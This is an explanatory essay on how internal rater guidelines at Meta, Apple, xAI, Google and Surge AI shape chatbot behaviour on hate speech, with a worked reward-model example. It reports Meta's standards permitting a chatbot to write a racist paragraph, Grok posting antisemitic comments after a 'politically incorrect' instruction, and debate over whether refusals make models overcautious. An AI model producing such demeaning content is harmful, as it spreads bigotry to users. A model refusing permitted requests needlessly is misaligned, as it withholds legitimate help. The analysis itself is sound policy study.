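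Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta would accept the passage on race and intelligence. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), she said the legal questions are unsettled, but that a platform producing troubling content itself is clearly different morally, ethically and technically from one allowing a user to post it.

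Removing a racist post from Facebook silences the person who wrote it. Meta also has to judge billions of posts after they are published, so a lenient rule can be a reasonable response to the risk of mistakes. When Meta AI writes a racist paragraph, however, the text comes from a system the company trained. If the model refuses, users can still write and post their own version, subject to the platform rules, so the refusal is less convenient for them but removes nothing they have said.

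A chatbot can also make a bad argument more persuasive. A user may have started with only a prejudice, and the accepted answer gives them a tidy paragraph with statistics and a confident ending. Someone who already trusts the assistant for homework or recipes may also be more likely to believe it than a stranger's post when it says the claim is a fact.

Meta appears to have set looser rules for its chatbots than for its users on insults to a group's intelligence, though one would expect stricter ones. The ten senators also distinguished users' speech from a chatbot's, writing that respecting users' speech was important but that letting a model feed such content to children was a different matter.

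The distinction is not entirely sharp, because the user chooses the subject and the conclusion. If a man asks for a racist paragraph and gets one, he is at least partly its author, as he would be if a ghostwriter had written it for him. But ghostwriters can refuse, and people generally hold them partly responsible for what they agree to write.

The distinction matters for liability under American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over other people's content, but it is uncertain how far this covers text that a company's own model generates. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the section, argued after the Reuters report that it should not protect AI-generated content, according to the investment platform Webull. Meta would rarely need that protection for the paragraph on race, because insulting a whole race is generally lawful in the United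 States. The protection matters more for a false story about a named person, who could sue for defamation.

### The case for the exception

Meta has not publicly defended the exception, but there is a reasonable case for some version of it. People have good reasons to ask for arguments they find repugnant. A student may want to practise rebutting race science, a novelist may need dialogue for a racist character, and a teacher may want an example of propaganda to analyse in class. A model that refuses all of them is less useful and treats them as suspects. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. In its Model Spec, it instructs models to write one-sided arguments even for unpopular positions, such as a defence of Stalin.

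"Demean" is also a broad word. A rule against every demeaning statement could stop a model from writing satire, summarising a hostile speech or joking about men who won't ask for directions. Raters will disagree about whether a joke demeans someone, and a model trained on their ratings may handle whole subjects too cautiously. Raters would agree more easily on a narrower question, such as whether a text compares people to monkeys.

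Refusal can also be opposed on principle. A few companies supply the assistants that many people now use to write, and if all of these assistants refuse to help with the same arguments, those arguments become harder to express. Someone who distrusts Meta's judgement on race or religion may prefer that its assistant help with any lawful request and let readers judge the result.

These points justify a narrower exception than the one Meta wrote. The request in Meta's example did not come from a student, novelist or teacher, and the answer Meta accepted presented the claim as true, without attributing it to anyone or mentioning its flaws. As quoted, the exception covered any demeaning statement about a protected group, not just satire or fiction.

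The appeal to free expression is also weaker because Meta restricts its chatbot in many other ways. Under the same standards, Meta AI had to refuse some requests for lawful pictures of a pop star and avoid saying "I recommend" when users asked for financial advice. Because Meta had accepted those limits, it needed a specific reason to regard a limit on racial insults as censorship.

Common Dreams recounts that staff who worked on Meta's AI products gave Reuters a less principled explanation, that the document reflected the company's emphasis on "boosting engagement with its chatbots". This may explain why the standards were generally permissive, but it explains the race example less well, because a company can make a chatbot entertaining without letting it argue that one race is inferior to another.

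Meta could have served nearly all the legitimate requests by letting the model describe a demeaning argument as long as it attributed the argument to the people who make it. The student would get the claim about test scores as its advocates put it, along with the reasons it fails. The novelist would get racist dialogue spoken by a character. The model would refuse a user who only wanted it to endorse the insult.

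## Reported internal guidelines at Apple, Google and xAI

In early 2025, Apple told the contractors who rated its AI models that an answer containing hate speech or bigotry fails, even if it is accurate and does what the user asked. Meta's exception for demeaning statements looks unusual next to that rule, though Apple's guidelines are the only others that the press has described in similar detail. Journalists have also reported on instructions at xAI, Google, OpenAI and Surge AI, which supplies data-labelling workers to AI developers. Those reports are more useful for understanding how such guidelines work than for comparing how each company treats protected groups.

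### How a guideline reaches a model

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer fine-tunes it, using feedback on its answers to adjust its behaviour. CBS News explains that developers write detailed manuals for this stage, which human reviewers or AI systems use to assess the answers.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT's answers. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT. Under one guide, answers should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Contractors must escalate prompts that raise possible safety concerns, so some hateful requests may go to other staff. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

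The ratings then become training data. In one common method, the developer collects pairs of answers, along with a record of which one the rater preferred, and trains a second model to predict those choices. This "reward model" gives each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

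The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose a user asks for an essay expressing contempt for Muslims, and raters compare a polite refusal with the finished essay. If their guideline treats the essay as harmful, they might prefer the refusal in 88 of 100 comparisons, and the reward model would learn to score the refusal about 2 points higher. If the company rewrites one line of the guideline to make such essays acceptable, without changing its usage policy, raters might prefer the refusal in only 27 of 100. The reward model would then learn to score the refusal about 1 point lower than the essay, and a chatbot trained on these scores would tend to write the essay.

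A usage policy affects the model only if someone turns it into training examples, rating instructions or a filter, so a line in a rater's guideline can matter more than one in the public policy. A new guideline may take effect gradually, however, because comparisons raters made under the old wording stay in the training data unless the developer removes them.

### Why internal and public rules differ

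A company's public and internal rules can differ for at least three reasons, only one of which means that the company is laxer in private.

The internal rule may be looser than the public one. Showing this requires an answer that the public rule forbids and the internal rule accepts, for the same product on the same date. Meta's chatbot standards come close, since they allowed insults that Meta's platform rules forbid, but the standards cover the chatbot's answers while the platform rules cover users' posts.

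An internal rule may instead be more detailed than a vague public one. Google's usage policy, for instance, bans hatred without listing any groups. Written instructions on which groups count are usually better than leaving each rater to guess. They also let the company decide contested questions, such as whether to protect refugees, without outsiders knowing the decision.

Or one of the texts may be out of date. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reports that anyone could still download version 3.1 of Apple's guidelines in April 2025. Apple had issued that version in September 2024 and had replaced it twice since. A reader who compared the old copy with a newer public rule could mistake a past difference for a current one. Inside a company, raters who have not received the new version continue to produce training data under the old one.

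### Apple's rules for rating answers

A confidential 170-page document dated 27 January 2025 replaced those two versions. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarises it, based on a copy from an anonymous source. Apple had not responded to the site's request for comment when the article appeared. The site suspected, but could not confirm, that the guidelines were for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features.

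Raters first score each answer on six qualities, including truthfulness, harmfulness and how well it follows the user's instructions. They then choose the better of two answers. Apple defined eight kinds of harm. One of them, "intolerant", covers hate speech, discrimination, prejudice, bigotry and bias.

An answer that fits any of the eight is "clearly harmful", regardless of its truth or intent. Apple's raters would therefore have had to fail the answer on race and intelligence that Meta accepted, because its claim about average test scores could not have excused the insult. The rating software enforces part of this rule by blocking the top satisfaction score for any answer a rater has marked as even slightly harmful.

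The definition of harm also affects how raters score refusals. They mark an answer down if it refuses a task without reason, but give credit for politely declining an unsafe request, so the same refusal can win or lose a comparison depending on whether the rater considers the request harmful. These rules settle how raters should weigh harm against helpfulness, which Meta has left open in its own standards.

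As summarised, the "intolerant" category names no protected characteristics, so raters have to decide whether an insult aimed at pensioners or undocumented migrants counts as bigotry. Apple's public principles are vaguer. In the text that Dataconomy reproduces, Apple promises to avoid "perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases" in its AI tools and models. The January guidelines are consistent with that promise but give raters more detail.

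Apple's list of harms includes hate speech, encouragement of suicide, and anything related to the company's own brand, news, people or products.

### Apple's March 2025 revision

Later in 2025, Politico compared guidelines that contractors used from 2024 to early 2025 with a version Apple issued in March. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes around DEI, vaccines*, the contractors worked for Transperfect, a translation and data company with about 200 people on the project in Barcelona. MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) quotes some of the old and new wording. The table shows the reported changes.

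| Subject | Earlier guidelines | March 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | A section defining it as harmful | No such section; discrimination still harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion policies | Not on the list of sensitive topics | On the list |
| Vaccines and elections | Not on the list | On the list |
| Disputed territories | On the list in general terms | Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan named |
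| A user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical" | Possible discrimination based on political affiliation | Possibly inflammatory, and a stereotype of a whole group |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

According to AppleInsider, the March document has 125 pages, so it may not be a later version of the 170-page ranking guidelines. Its edits therefore do not show that Apple removed the "intolerant" category from those guidelines.

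The deleted section said that intolerance includes "discrimination, prejudice, and bigotry" and is marked by a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality. Keeping only "discrimination" could narrow the rule, because a rater who took the word literally might hesitate to mark as harmful an essay expressing contempt for Muslims. Apple probably has other rules against hate speech, though. There appears to be no public example of an answer that raters had to fail in 2024 but accept after March 2025, which would be the best evidence of a looser rule.

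Removing "systemic racism" is also compatible with Apple's public promise about systemic biases, because raters can penalise a stereotype without a theory of where it comes from. The deletion could matter more for answers about racism itself. If a user asks why Black Americans have less wealth on average, a rater with no guidance on systemic racism may be less sure whether an answer that discusses it is informative or one-sided.

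#### Trump supporters

Apple's earlier guidelines treated a hostile question about Trump supporters as possible discrimination "based on political affiliation". None of the public lists compared above names political views, so Apple's raters worked from a broader idea of discrimination than any of those lists expressly states.

In March, Apple told raters to scrutinise the word "radical" because people might see it as inflammatory or judgemental. AppleInsider calls this an escalation "from discriminatory to inflammatory". One could equally call it a reduction, because Apple still classed discrimination as harmful, whereas an inflammatory word may only need careful handling. The new explanation also applies more widely, because raters can object to stereotyping any group without first deciding whether political affiliation is a protected characteristic.

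Neither version, as quoted, specifies the best answer. A chatbot could decline the question, or it could point out that Trump's supporters hold varied views and then describe research on the most extreme ones. The second answer would be more useful and would not insult anyone.

#### The denials

Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false", but also said that it regularly updates the topics it uses to evaluate models. Transperfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, denied "these claims" without specifying which ones. He said the company had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which had changed any policy. As 9to5Mac pointed out, Apple did not deny the specific edits, so the dispute is mostly about whether they amount to a change of policy.

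MobileSyrup thought the edits were probably a response to President Trump's campaign against diversity programmes. AppleInsider considered them routine, since marking a topic as controversial mainly requires raters to look for more context and evidence in the answer. It also warned that anonymous sources often have a grievance. The timing and the choice of diversity policies as a new sensitive topic both fit the political explanation, but Apple also added Kashmir and Taiwan, which have little to do with Trump's domestic agenda. The July 2025 order on "woke AI" cannot explain the edits, because Apple made them four months earlier.

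Even if Apple acted for political reasons, the effect on its models could be small. 9to5Mac notes that the added detail about Trump did not change how the model should ultimately behave towards him. Measuring the effect would require comparing the models' answers before and after the revision, rather than counting how often Apple used his name.

### xAI's tutors and Grok's public instructions

xAI calls its raters "AI tutors". In February 2025 Business Insider reported on their instructions, which told them to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to CBS News. The onboarding documents also said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and that it should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. xAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or disputed the documents.

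The last instruction is sensible and resembles OpenAI's rule that a model should give views attention in proportion to the evidence for them. If applied properly, the instruction would have ruled out the paragraph on race and intelligence that Meta accepted.

"Woke ideology" is a much less precise term. Some tutors might apply it only to answers that lecture the user, while others might mark down an accurate answer about caste discrimination in hiring because it discusses prejudice at all. An instruction like this could affect protected groups even if it doesn't name them or permit insults.

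The instruction to tutors did not contradict xAI's public usage policy, which had no rule on hate or discrimination in 2025. Outsiders therefore could not have guessed from the policy what tutors were looking for.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that later that year, over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek writes that likely causes were Grok's training, including how xAI told it to respond, and the material it draws on. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

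Unlike a change to a rater's guideline, a change to standing instructions of this kind takes effect at once, and the company can reverse it just as quickly. Because xAI had published the text, outsiders could connect the new line with the posts within days, though the line may not have been the only cause. A change to the tutors' guidelines would not have been public.

### Outsourced rating at Google and Surge AI

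Google uses raters who work for contractors such as GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic raters told The Guardian in 2025 that they faced tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines, according to Futurism. One said they did not know how Google used their work. Those conditions make inconsistent ratings more likely, especially on questions that require judgement, such as whether a joke about a religion attacks its followers.

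Google says that raters' scores do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, the guideline may still influence models, but less directly than in the Muslim essay example. A company can use ratings to choose which version of a model to release, and if the guideline treats refusals as poor answers, the version that refuses less often will score higher.

Google's public guidelines for the Gemini app defer to the law without naming a country, so raters need a more specific rule or have to supply their own. Google has not published its guidelines for Gemini raters. It does publish its guidelines for search raters, which it began doing after they had leaked repeatedly, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google can evidently publish such a document without making the rating system unworkable.

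Surge AI acts as an intermediary between AI developers and raters, hiring contractors through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech to train commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude. According to Futurism, the business magazine Inc. found a set of Surge AI's safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, that cover hate speech among other subjects.

This gap is the one most likely to be due to the guidelines' age. Surge AI last revised them a month after Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy took effect, and Anthropic has changed its list of protected characteristics twice since then. Surge AI may have since replaced the guidelines, or given workers on each project separate instructions from the client, so an old copy does not show that anyone trained a recent Claude model on outdated rules.

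A shared guideline could nevertheless make a model follow its developer's list of protected characteristics less closely. If a labelling firm used one definition of hate for several developers, their models would learn similar limits, even if one developer's policy named caste and another's named no traits. To prevent this, a developer would have to supply its own definition and check a sample of the firm's ratings against it.
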